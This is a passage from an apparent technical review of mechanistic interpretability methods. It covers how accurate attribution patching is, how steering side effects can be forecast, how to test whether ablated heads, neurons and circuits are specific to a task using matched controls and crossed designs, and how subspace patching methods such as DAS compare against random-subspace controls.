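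Gradient estimates can be poor inside the network. A report on the LessWrong forum, *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, found that attribution patching captured only 23 to 47 per cent of the measured effect across three model families. If it captured the same share of off-target changes, an estimate of 0.1 logits would correspond to a real change of between 0.21 and 0.43, and the ratio of 40 from the linear example would fall to between 9 and 19.

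Relative errors are probably larger for off-target outputs. The forum report gives a formula for how far a researcher can push an activation before the quadratic and cubic terms reach a chosen fraction of the linear one. If we leave out the cubic term and set the fraction to one half, this distance is the slope divided by the curvature. In the earlier example, the off-target output has a slope of 0.05 and a curvature of 0.2, so the distance is 0.25, an eighth of the intervention's length. A target output with a slope of 2 and the same curvature would have a distance of 10. So the first-order estimate of the side effect becomes less reliable as the direction better avoids the off-target output to first order. Zhang and Wang recommend using absolute error bounds when the estimate is close to zero.

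The forum report tested the full formula on eight models with 120 inputs each. The formula's predictions correlated at between 0.49 and 0.80 with the distance at which the response actually stopped being linear. At a commonly used steering strength, the response was no longer linear on 92 per cent of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method.

However, a nonlinear response can still be specific. On a benchmark that requires a model to forget dangerous knowledge while keeping its general abilities, the standard strength worked even though it was between 3.1 and 53.7 times the predicted distance. Reducing the strength to the predicted distance removed less of the knowledge and lowered general ability below the benchmark's minimum.

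Researchers can improve the estimates without running every patch. Zhang and Wang divide the change into K small steps and correct for curvature at each, which reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². With five steps, this lowered the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) describes another method, which learns the pattern of the errors from a few real patches and uses it to correct the remaining estimates.

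### Forecasting side effects before intervening

Two studies from 2026 tested whether the side effects of steering can be predicted from measurements of the unmodified model. Neither study used patching or ablation, but the gradient argument applies to any small change in an activation.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards behaviours such as thoroughness and measured the effect on 67 behaviours. Another language model scored each response from 1 to 4. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs they tested showed a statistically significant side effect.

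To forecast these effects, they used only text that the models had produced without steering. They fitted a matrix W that predicts the activation four or five layers later from the activation at the steering layer, and a linear probe r for each behaviour. The forecast for steering along direction v is

predicted effect = (W v) · r

This is a learned version of the gradient term, in which W estimates how the change travels through the layers and r estimates how the behaviour depends on the result. For each held-out behaviour, Ong and colleagues compared the predicted ranking of side effects with the measured one. The average rank correlation was between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the model and the test. Two measurements of the side effects on separate sets of prompts had a correlation between 0.79 and 0.91, so the predictions were far from the best possible.

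The forecasts were better at predicting whether a behaviour would increase or decrease. Among the 10 per cent of side effects predicted to be largest, they were right in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. The size of a side effect depended mostly on which behaviour was affected, and a behaviour's average response to other steering directions identified the largest side effects better than the forecasts did.

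The linear approximation doesn't seem to be the main source of error. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and applied their probes to the resulting activations, the correlation was still only 0.27 to 0.45. The scores also changed almost linearly with steering strength, unlike the response in the forum report. One possible reason for the difference is that they averaged over many prompts and used only strengths at which the text remained coherent.

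A simpler method compares the steering directions of two behaviours by their cosine similarity. Even the best version explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. Cosine similarity is the same whichever of the two behaviours is steered, but the side effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent.

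In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) took 300 SAE features in each of four models, added each feature's direction to the activations, and counted how many features in a later layer changed by more than 0.05. To first order, a later feature changes by the dot product of its gradient and the added direction, so a direction that overlaps with many of these gradients should disturb many features.

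Duan tried to predict the count from properties such as the feature's direction, how often it fires with other features, and its direct effect on the logits. He then used similar predictions to choose one group of features that should steer cleanly and another that should steer messily, and tested both on new text. The last column shows how many fewer later features the clean group disturbed for the same size of effect on the logits.

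| Model | Correlation, all properties except activation size | Correlation, geometry only | Reduction on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.56 | 0.51 | 13% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.61 | 0.09 | 4% (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.38 | 0.33 | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 26% |

Geometry was almost sufficient as the only predictor in GPT-2 but nearly useless in Pythia. Duan also used geometry alone to choose the two groups in GPT-2. The best single predictor differed between models, so a researcher would have to refit the method for each one. In GPT-2, the clean group's advantage held at strengths of 0.5 and 1 but weakened at 2, as expected if the curvature matters more at higher strengths.

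### Equal lengths, different concepts

The basic bound is the same for all patches of a given length, whatever their direction. If three patches of length 2 carry the landmark's city, its country, and a random vector, they all have the same limit on their off-target change, but their actual effects can be very different. In the experiments by Ong and colleagues, random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, while the median significant side effect of a learned direction was between 0.20 and 0.25.

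The gradient version distinguishes between directions only by how they affect the outputs the researcher has listed. If a patch changes "Rome" to "Paris" with a guaranteed ratio of 8, it may have carried information about the city, the country or the words that usually follow the landmark's name, and the guarantee is equally valid in all three cases.

Gupta and Gupta used random vectors of the same length as a control, which can at least separate the effect of the steering vector's direction from the effect of its length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds a second control, which adjusts the strength of the random vectors until the KL divergence they cause on off-target prompts is within 10 per cent of the steering vector's, if such a strength exists. This lets researchers compare target effects when side effects are nearly equal.

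## Testing the specificity of ablated heads, neurons and circuits

Researchers can use random vectors as controls when they push activations along a direction, but the natural controls for heads, neurons and MLP blocks are other components of the same network. For example, if ablating five of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads makes the model worse at copying words, a researcher can ablate another five and check whether copying gets worse by as much.

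A full test has four steps:

1. Split the target task's examples in two. Measure each component's effect on the first half and select the components with the largest effects.
2. Ablate the selected components on the second half.
3. Ablate matched controls on the same examples.
4. Repeat both ablations on off-target tasks.

### Keeping selection and testing apart

The components with the largest measured effects are selected partly because noise inflated their measurements. Suppose that no head in GPT-2 small affects a task, but noise throws each measurement off by about 0.1 nats (the unit of natural log-probability). The top five of the 144 heads would still appear to have an average effect of about 0.22 nats. On new examples, their average would be around zero.

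But new examples may be too similar to the old ones if they share templates or names. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) took more care to avoid this in *Copying Before Suppression*, which studies an early stage of training when language models prefer the wrong name in the IOI task. They chose heads on one set of prompts, ranked them on another, and then fixed the selection. They split the remaining names and templates into two groups, using one to compute the heads' average outputs and the other to test the effect of inserting those averages.

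The replacement raised the correct name's logit relative to the wrong name's by 0.180 to 0.804 in four models. Dahiya and Blondin computed confidence intervals by resampling whole templates and then prompts within each template, because prompts with the same template tend to give similar results. All four intervals excluded zero. On a stricter measure, which also requires the correct name to gain on an unrelated third name, only two of the four intervals excluded zero.

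### Matching the controls

A control set is fair only if ablating it would do about as much general damage as ablating the selected set. It should have the same number of components of each type, since an MLP block has many times more parameters than a single head. It should also come from the same layers, because every later layer can use what an early layer adds to the residual stream.

Differences in activity between the tested neurons and the control neurons are easy to overlook. Setting a neuron to zero does nothing if its activation was already zero, so a set of mostly inactive neurons is too weak a control for a set of active ones.

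In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models that process speech whether a person describing a picture was cognitively healthy or impaired. For each of the two answers, they selected the 0.5 per cent of MLP neurons whose firing frequency most favoured that answer. They then ablated these neurons on recordings of people whose speech had not been used in the selection.

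Across five models and several input formats, ablating seven of the 24 sets of neurons shifted the decision significantly more than ablating random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. In one model, the ablation changed 88 per cent of the correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16 per cent for random sets. Zhao and colleagues then retested the eight strongest sets against controls that also matched how often and how strongly the neurons fired, and two of the eight failed.

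The models also answered questions about the speaker's gender as an off-target task. Ablating the four strongest sets left these answers unchanged, while ablating neurons selected for gender strongly affected them. The second result matters because it shows such an ablation can disrupt the off-target task.

The effect was concentrated in the selected neurons, but a linear classifier could detect impairment about as well from random neurons as from those.

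Controls can also be matched too closely. If a researcher accepts only controls that change the answer as much as the selected set does, the selected set can't show a larger effect than its controls.

To get a p-value, the researcher draws many controls and counts how many have an effect at least as large as the selected set's. If k of B controls do, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the selected set itself as one of the draws, so p cannot be zero. The smallest possible value is 0.001 with 1,000 controls and 0.048 with 20. Zhao and colleagues drew 20 random controls for each set but report p-values below 0.048, presumably by assuming a shape for the control distribution.

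### Five heads in GPT-2 small

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) applied the whole procedure to a simple copying task. Each prompt lists four words and then repeats the first three, as in "apple chair river stone. apple chair river", and the model should continue with "stone". Huang used half of the 200 examples for selection and half for testing. The off-target task was addition, with prompts such as "Q: 7+5=".

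The study began with a bug in existing code. Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The network joins the outputs of all 12 heads into one vector and multiplies it by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes the heads together. The code zeroed 64 numbers after this multiplication, so it removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

For example, suppose two heads produce 3 and 1, and the projection outputs their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Ablating the first head properly replaces the 3 with 0, so the outputs become 1 and −1. Zeroing the first output instead gives 0 and 2, and the 2 still depends on both heads.

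Huang moved the ablation to before the projection and compared the two versions. The effects of the two versions across the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. Automatic tests now check that the ablation zeroes only the requested head's numbers and that switching it off restores the original output.

With the corrected code, Huang measured how much each ablation lowered the log-probability of the right answer. Accuracy would have been a poor measure, since GPT-2 got 99.5 per cent of the copying examples right and none of the sums. The ranges in the table cover the middle 90 per cent of results from 1,000 random sets of five heads.

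| Model and measurement | Selected heads | Random heads, mean | Random heads, range | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, effect on copying | 0.412 | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 | 0.001 |
| GPT-2 small, copying minus arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.011 | −0.130 to 0.163 | 0.078 |
| DistilGPT2, effect on copying | 0.586 | 0.080 | −0.026 to 0.231 | 0.001 |
| DistilGPT2, copying minus arithmetic | 0.492 | 0.023 | −0.159 to 0.222 | 0.001 |

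In GPT-2 small, none of the 1,000 random sets of heads affected copying as much as the selected heads did. Control sets from the same layers had little more effect than the random sets, with a mean of 0.051. These controls replaced each selected head with a distinct control head from its layer. Three of the five selected heads were in the first layer, so independent draws could have picked the same control head for all three.

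So the five heads matter far more for copying than most heads do, but they may matter just as much for other tasks. The comparison with random heads can't rule this out, because ablating a head that the whole network relies on would also hurt copying far more than ablating a random head. Testing specificity requires ablating the same five heads and measuring the effect on other tasks as well.

Subtracting one row of the table from the other suggests that this may have happened. The selected heads had an effect of 0.412 on copying, which was 0.139 more than their effect on arithmetic, so ablating them lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by 0.273. For random heads, the average drop was about 0.018. The selected heads had about 14 times the average random effect on copying and about 15 times the average random effect on arithmetic. Four of the five selected heads are in the first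 two layers, where a head can influence almost everything that follows.

The p-value of 0.078 means that 77 of the 1,000 random sets had at least as large an advantage on copying. The p-value is a ranking among heads, so more examples would make it more precise but not necessarily smaller. Huang ran the study once more with 500 examples per task, after committing to report the result whatever it was. The advantage fell to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274.

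By contrast, the selected heads in DistilGPT2, a smaller model with the same kind of architecture, had a clear advantage on copying. This shows that the procedure can detect such an advantage.

The study has two weaknesses as a test of specificity. GPT-2 can't do the sums, so a drop in log-probability on them may only mean that the model assigns less probability to numbers in general. Huang also ablated the heads one at a time and averaged the effects, so backup heads could have hidden some of the ablated heads' importance.

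### Crossing six circuits with six tasks

If a researcher tests only one off-target task, the measured specificity depends heavily on which task they picked. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated a separate circuit for each of six tasks. A circuit is a set of components that supposedly carry out a task together. Testing every circuit on every task extends the neuropsychologists' double dissociation from two lesions to six.

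Li and Subramani tested five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects described in the prompt, and the science question sets ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated the effect of patching each component and kept the top 10 per cent. The components kept for at least half of the examples formed the task's circuit. Li and Subramani then set each circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples per task.

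For a task A, the specificity gap is

gap = drop on A from A's own circuit − average drop on A from the other five circuits

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 55 points on average, the gap is 5 points. Each gap compares drops on the same task, so a task can't get a positive gap just because it is easy to disrupt. A circuit that harms every task could still raise its own task's gap, but it lowers the gaps of the other five, and these effects cancel out in the average over all six.

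Li and Subramani built circuits from whole heads and MLP blocks, and separately from individual MLP neurons. They estimated patching effects with two gradient-based methods. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between two prompts, and RelP changes how the gradient passes through the network's nonlinear parts.

| Circuit made of | Method | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation | Median reuse |
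|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 | 3.9% |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 | 4.5% |

The gaps are in percentage points of accuracy. Ablating circuits of heads and MLP blocks harmed other tasks almost as much as the circuits' own tasks. The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points, while the other three models had gaps close to zero. Neuron circuits were much more specific with both methods and both kinds of ablation.

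The last column gives consistency, the share of a single example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. For neurons it is about 4 per cent, so most of the neurons that mattered on one example mattered on fewer than half of the others. One kind of circuit therefore stayed much the same across a task's examples and the other was specific to the task, but neither had both properties.

The gap is small for heads and MLP blocks largely because circuits for different tasks overlap. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. In the Gemma models, some pairs of tasks had identical circuits, so ablating one is the same as ablating the other. Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did, since EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the *same* task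 had an overlap of only 0.23.

The size of the circuits probably matters too. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit consists of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Zeroing nearly every MLP block would presumably ruin performance on any task, and once accuracy is down to chance, it can't show which circuit did more damage. The remaining blocks are also too few for a control of the same size and type. By comparison, an average neuron circuit contains less than 1 per cent of the model's MLP neurons.

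Results for other circuit sizes suggest that this is only part of the explanation. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 per cent of components for each example, the addition circuit became specific in most models, but at 5 per cent and above there was little gap for most tasks. For neurons, raising the share from 10 to 30 per cent reduced the gap to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and 14.8 with RelP, both still far above the figures for heads and MLP blocks.

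### The exceptions, and SAE features

Li and Subramani also looked for specificity in the parts that circuits don't share. They took the components that appeared for every example of a task, and compared those shared by two tasks with those unique to one. For five of the tasks, ablating the shared components did the most harm. Ablating the components unique to one of these tasks either did little damage or harmed other tasks at least as much as that one.

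Addition was the exception. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95 per cent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 per cent of its accuracy on the other tasks.

IOI was an exception among the neuron circuits, because ablating its circuit didn't lower accuracy on IOI. A follow-up with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Ablating the features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by between 12 and 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples. The procedure kept only what recurred, so it left out the features that pick out the name.

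In Gemma 2 2B, SAE features gave smaller circuits than neurons did, with an average of 226 features against 2,242 neurons, but not more specific ones. The average gap was 28.3 per cent of the original accuracy for features, 29.7 per cent for neurons, and −0.2 per cent for heads and MLP blocks. Average reuse rose from 9.4 per cent for neurons to 17.3 per cent for features, mostly because of addition, while reuse for heads and MLP blocks was at least 91 per cent on every task.

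### Is sharing a failure?

Li and Subramani raise the possibility that a low specificity gap reflects how networks work rather than a flaw in the circuits. A network may learn general operations, such as finding the relevant words in a prompt, and use them in many tasks.

They found some evidence for this in Llama-3.2-3B, where all six circuits shared 17 components. One of these, a head in layer 15, directed much of its attention to the digits in addition, the true and false values in Boolean logic, and the names in IOI. It would be false to say that this head does addition, but it might find the words that the task is about. Even if it does, it would fail any specificity test that compares these three tasks.

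The off-target tasks should therefore not need the proposed operation. Gema and colleagues, for example, tested retrieval heads on tasks that require no retrieval. For the head in layer 15, a researcher would need to ablate or patch the head on a task in which the model doesn't have to pick out particular words. Attention weights wouldn't be enough, because they only show where a head reads from. The question is even more open for the other shared components, since 14 of the 17 are MLP blocks, which Li and Subramani left for later work.

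Overlap between circuits isn't enough to show a shared operation either. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that in GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for IOI and for a task about coloured objects shared 78 per cent of their heads, which they took as evidence of a common algorithm. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap between tasks as different as addition and science questions. The claim of a common algorithm still needs a comparison with a task that shouldn't use that algorithm.

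### Studies that find task-specific heads

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that zeroing just five attention heads can lower performance on a task by up to 60 per cent while largely preserving unrelated abilities. They studied Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming.

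To find the heads, they ablated many random subsets of heads and fitted a regression to attribute the changes in accuracy to a few individual heads. They selected the mathematics heads using 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Ablating these heads also lowered performance on a separate arithmetic dataset, so the effect wasn't limited to word problems.

Bair and colleagues checked specificity with general benchmarks such as HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and MMLU, which tests academic knowledge. These benchmarks can show whether other tasks also rely on an ablated head. They found what they call universal heads, whose ablation severely damages performance on many tasks at once.

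The method can't expose shared MLP blocks because it never ablates any. This may largely explain why the two studies disagree. Li and Subramani ablated up to a tenth of the network rather than five heads, and the components they found in every circuit were mainly MLP blocks. Both studies could be right if a few heads are specific to a task but depend on MLP blocks that serve every task. Bair and colleagues note that the five heads are not enough to perform the task, and that important processing also takes place elsewhere.

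The check could also miss a head that serves a narrower group of tasks. The general benchmarks offer a fixed set of answers, while programming problems require the model to write many tokens. A head that keeps long outputs coherent could look like a programming head if a researcher compared only these two kinds of task. Whether Gema and colleagues' retrieval heads appeared specific also depended on the control task. The crossed design would help here too, for example if a researcher ablated the mathematics heads and the programming heads in turn and tested the model on both tasks each time.

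### Checking the results during an experiment

Adding examples until a p-value of 0.078 drops below 0.05 raises the false positive rate of an ordinary significance test. If a researcher tests at five equally spaced points and stops at the first p below 0.05, the rate is about 14 per cent instead of 5. Huang avoided this problem by fixing the size of the rerun in advance.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a way to keep checking. The method applies to any score between 0 and 1, such as recovery with values outside that range cut off. For a fixed number of runs n, a simple confidence interval is the average score plus or minus

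√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the accepted chance of error, say 0.05. To make the interval valid at every n at once, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ / (π²n²). These smaller error chances add up to δ over all possible values of n, so the researcher can look after every run and stop at any time. With 2,000 runs, the margin grows from 0.030 to 0.070.

A second method gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible value m of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The interval excludes every m for which the money reaches 20 units.

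In a test on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, both methods used the same scores. For a circuit of 13 heads with an average recovery of 0.972, the betting method took 102 runs to establish a recovery of at least 0.90, and the simpler method took 1,875. After 2,000 runs, the margin was about 0.005 for the betting method and 0.070 for the simpler one.

Researchers may also want to focus on the interventions that seem most likely to fail. Suppose 90 per cent of the patches a claim covers come from famous landmarks, with a recovery of 0.9, and 10 per cent from obscure ones, with a recovery of 0.2. The true average is 0.83, but a researcher who draws half of the patches from each group would underestimate it at 0.55.

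The researcher can correct for this by weighting each score by how common the intervention is in the population the claim covers, divided by how often the researcher drew it. Here the weights are 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the weighted average is again 0.83. Asiaee always draws a fixed share of the interventions from the original population, which keeps the weights from becoming too large. The researcher can change the rest of the sampling plan as results come in, as long as they make each change before measuring the next score.

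This flexibility didn't save time in Asiaee's own comparison, which used simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Plain random sampling took a median of 88 runs to show that a poor version fell short of a threshold, while a sampler that learned from earlier failures took 118. Plain sampling took 1,217 runs to show that a good version met a threshold, and the other sampler took 3,800.

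Testing many components requires a separate correction. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of components. Correcting for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would widen the simpler method's margin after 2,000 runs only from 0.070 to 0.078.

These intervals cover a score averaged over a stated population of inputs and interventions, and changing that population can shift the score by more than the margin of error. One simplified digit network agreed with the original network on 99.0 per cent of interventions when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but on only 68.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent.

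To support a claim of specificity, the score must also include the off-target effect. A researcher could pair each target prompt with an off-target prompt, apply the same ablation to both, and compute the interval for the difference between the two effects. Each effect lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 1, and the simpler method's margin after 2,000 runs doubles to 0.14. This interval covers only the variation between prompts, so matched controls are still needed to test whether ablating other heads would have the same effect.

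## Measuring the specificity of a patched subspace

A network has a finite number of heads, neurons and MLP blocks, but its activation spaces contain infinitely many subspaces, so a researcher or a training procedure has to choose one that supposedly carries the concept. This makes it possible to isolate a concept that spans many neurons, but it also makes it easy to find a subspace that changes the output for some other reason, especially with methods that search for a large effect.

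### Patching part of a vector

Let h_b be the activation in the run the researcher wants to change (the destination run, which this literature calls the base run) and h_s the activation at the same site in the source run. Their difference is Δ = h_s − h_b. Whole-state patching adds all of Δ to h_b, which turns it into h_s. Subspace patching adds only the part of Δ that lies in the chosen subspace:

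patched activation = h_b + PPᵀΔ

The k columns of P are unit vectors that span the subspace and are at right angles to one another, so k is the rank of the subspace. Multiplying a vector by PPᵀ keeps only the part inside the subspace. For a single direction d, PPᵀΔ is (d·Δ)d. Patching the orthogonal complement, which is all directions at right angles to the subspace, adds Δ − PPᵀΔ instead of PPᵀΔ.

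Suppose an activation has two entries and is (1, 1) on the Colosseum prompt and (4, 3) on the Louvre prompt, so Δ = (3, 2). Patching the first entry from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run gives (4, 1), and patching its complement gives (1, 3). Neither state occurs in either run. Patching along a direction that mixes the two entries, such as d = (0.6, 0.8), adds 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (3.04, 3.72), so the second entry is higher than in the Louvre run. A subspace patch never moves the activation further than patching the whole state does, but it can set entries to values that neither prompt produces.

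### How distributed alignment search works

Some methods choose directions without running any patches, for example by subtracting the average activation for one answer from the average for another. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the subspace on the results of patching:

1. State the hypothesis as a small causal model, such as landmark → city → answer, and choose a site and a rank k.
2. Start with k random directions at right angles.
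3. Take a pair of prompts, patch the subspace from the source run into the base run, and let the rest of the network recompute.
4. Compare the output with the answer that the causal model predicts, here the source landmark's city. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of that answer.
5. Rotate the directions to reduce the loss, leaving the network's own weights alone, and repeat over many pairs.
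6. Measure IIA on pairs kept out of training.

The rank of the subspace is also a choice. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained DAS subspaces of between 1 and 32 dimensions to encode whether an answer is correct. The best rank was between 1 and 5 in all five models, and in four of them a rank of 32 did worse than the best low-rank alternative.

These steps don't measure what else the patch changes. If every training prompt is about a landmark's city, a subspace that also encodes its country, language and age has just as low a loss as one that encodes only the city.

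### Cause and isolation

*RAVEL* addressed this in 2024 by testing each subspace on several attributes of the same entity. If a subspace carries a city's country, patching it from Rome into a prompt about Paris should change the country to Italy (cause) but leave the language and the continent alone (isolation). The scores are

cause = share of runs asking about the target attribute that give the source's value

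isolation = share of runs asking about another attribute that give the base's own value, averaged over those attributes

disentangle = (cause + isolation) / 2

The overall score is the ordinary average of the cause and isolation scores, so a patch that does nothing gets 0.5. Patching the whole state between two cities that differ in every attribute should also get about 0.5, because it should score high on cause and low on isolation. The useful part of the scale therefore starts at about 0.5.

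*RAVEL* also introduces a multi-task version of DAS, which adds training prompts about the other attributes. For these prompts, the correct answer after the patch is the original answer. This version did best in the paper's comparison of methods on Llama 2 7B.

A year later, *MIB* compared DAS with sparse autoencoder features and with ordinary neurons. DAS was best at locating causal variables, and SAE features were no better than neurons. DAS has an advantage because it trains on the patched outputs, while an SAE only learns to reconstruct activations. On the pairs taken from *RAVEL*, whole-state patching failed completely, as it should, because it carries over every attribute at once. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a 2025 shared task extending the benchmark described scores above DAS as significant gains. They ask what a higher score is worth, which depends largely on what researchers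 compare it with.

### Random subspaces of equal rank

The most common comparison is with random subspaces of the same rank. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B was given a dozen examples of a relation, such as country to capital, followed by a new query. The researchers selected the directions at layer 30 that varied most closely with the answers, about 70 of the 4,096. When they patched this subspace from a prompt about one relation into a prompt about another, 58.8 per cent of the predictions followed the first relation. Patching a random subspace of the same rank gave 2.3 per cent, no better than the 2.5 per cent without a patch.

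The gap between a learned subspace and a random one of the same rank is less impressive than it looks, because patches of equal rank can move the activation by different amounts. A random subspace of rank k in n dimensions contains, on average, k/n of the squared length of Δ, the difference between the original activation and the one patched in. With k = 73 and n = 4,096 that is 1.8 per cent, so the random patch moves the activation only about 13 per cent as far as whole-state patching does. A learned subspace can easily contain much more of Δ. In a large model, almost any subspace that researchers choose for a reason will therefore outperform a random one.

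Tang and colleagues also tried a subspace estimated from an unrelated task, which achieved 3.3 per cent. This is a better control, because activations are more likely to vary a lot along directions chosen in a similar way.

How much that variation matters is clear from Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. A prior-data fitted network is a transformer trained on many synthetic datasets, so that it can predict the missing values of a new dataset in a single pass. The researchers gave such networks sine waves and looked for the directions that encode frequency. They computed the principal components of the activations, which are orthogonal directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and ranked these by their correlation with frequency. After patching the top-ranked directions from wave B into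 the run on wave A, they measured

causal effect = 1 − (patched prediction's squared distance from B's) / (A's squared distance from B's)

In networks trained only on data from decision trees, the top 16 of 192 directions had a causal effect of 0.68. Sixteen random directions had an effect of 0.06, and the 16 directions least correlated with frequency had an effect of 0.01.

For real datasets, which have no known frequency, the researchers ranked the directions of a larger network, TabPFN 2.5, by variance alone. Patching the top 64 of 192 directions at the middle layer still transferred 85 to 95 per cent of the effect of whole-state patching in seven of eight pairs of datasets. Random sets of 64 transferred 6 to 35 per cent, and the 64 with the lowest variance transferred at most 2 per cent. High variance alone is thus enough to beat a random control by a wide margin. To credit the 0.68 to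 frequency in particular, one would want control directions with as much variance as the top 16.

Sometimes the random subspace has the larger effect. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A linear probe on the residual stream could partly recover the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. The researchers then compared the loss of accuracy from removing the directions that best encoded this distance with the loss from removing random directions.

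| Directions removed (of 64) | Accuracy lost, distance subspace | Accuracy lost, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |

The random control is useful because it shows that the test can detect damage. But it is hardly a neutral baseline if removing two of 64 directions lowers accuracy by a fifth. In such a narrow network, a random direction probably overlaps with something important. The method also removes the activation's entire component along a direction, including its mean, so some of the damage may come from the spoofing that occurs with zero ablation.

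The same researchers also removed these directions from the query and key vectors, which determine where an attention head reads from. Removing eight dimensions there lowered the attention on the matching bracket by 0.778, from almost 1, which suggests that the network does use distance. Removing a subspace therefore shows only whether the network uses it at the place where it was removed.

Steering avoids the problem of unequal size because a researcher can add a learned direction and a random one at the same length. Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B with the direction that best separated correct from incorrect answers. The model's error rate fell by 9.1 percentage points between the most negative and the most positive strength. It fell by 0.8 points with a random direction and by 0.3 points with a direction orthogonal to the learned one. The agreement between the two controls adds little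 evidence, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost orthogonal to the learned one. Both controls show that the learned direction affects the error rate more than an arbitrary direction of equal length, but neither tests whether it changes anything besides correctness.

### The complement and the whole state

Patching the complement tests whether activations outside the subspace can also produce the effect. This control is demanding when the subspace is small. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues shuffled the labels of the examples in the prompt, then patched activations from the intact prompt into the run on the shuffled prompt.

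| Patch | Dimensions | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Learned subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Complement | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole state | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

The model's accuracy on the intact prompt was 66.0 per cent. Patching the whole state recovered nearly all of the accuracy gap, so the site carries nearly all the information needed for the task. If patching the subspace had failed, the researchers could have attributed the failure to their choice of directions rather than to the site.

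The subspace and the complement together recover 78.8 per cent, which leaves 19.3 points of the whole-state recovery unaccounted for. Accuracy misses contributions that don't change the top answer, so the complement may contribute even when its recovery is zero.

Reading all three patches together separates cases that the subspace result alone can't:

| Subspace | Complement | Whole state | Likely reading |
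|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Near zero | Large | The subspace carries most of the effect |
| Large | Large | Large | Either part is enough |
| Small | Small | Large | The effect needs both parts |
| Large | Negative | Smaller | The two parts oppose each other |

### When a part exceeds the whole

The last row looks like a curiosity, but for trained subspaces it is the usual case. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain it with a short piece of algebra. Let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. To first order, ignoring the curvature terms, patching a direction d changes the output by

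e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

and whole-state patching changes it by w·Δ. Splitting Δ into orthogonal parts and adding them up again returns Δ, so the effects of the parts must add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts have a negative total, and whenever they do, it does.

For the earlier two-entry activation, the output is the first entry minus the second, which represents the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". The output's gradient is therefore (1, −1).

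| Patch into the Colosseum run | Activation | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0 | |
| First entry | (4, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Second entry | (1, 3) | −2 | −2 |
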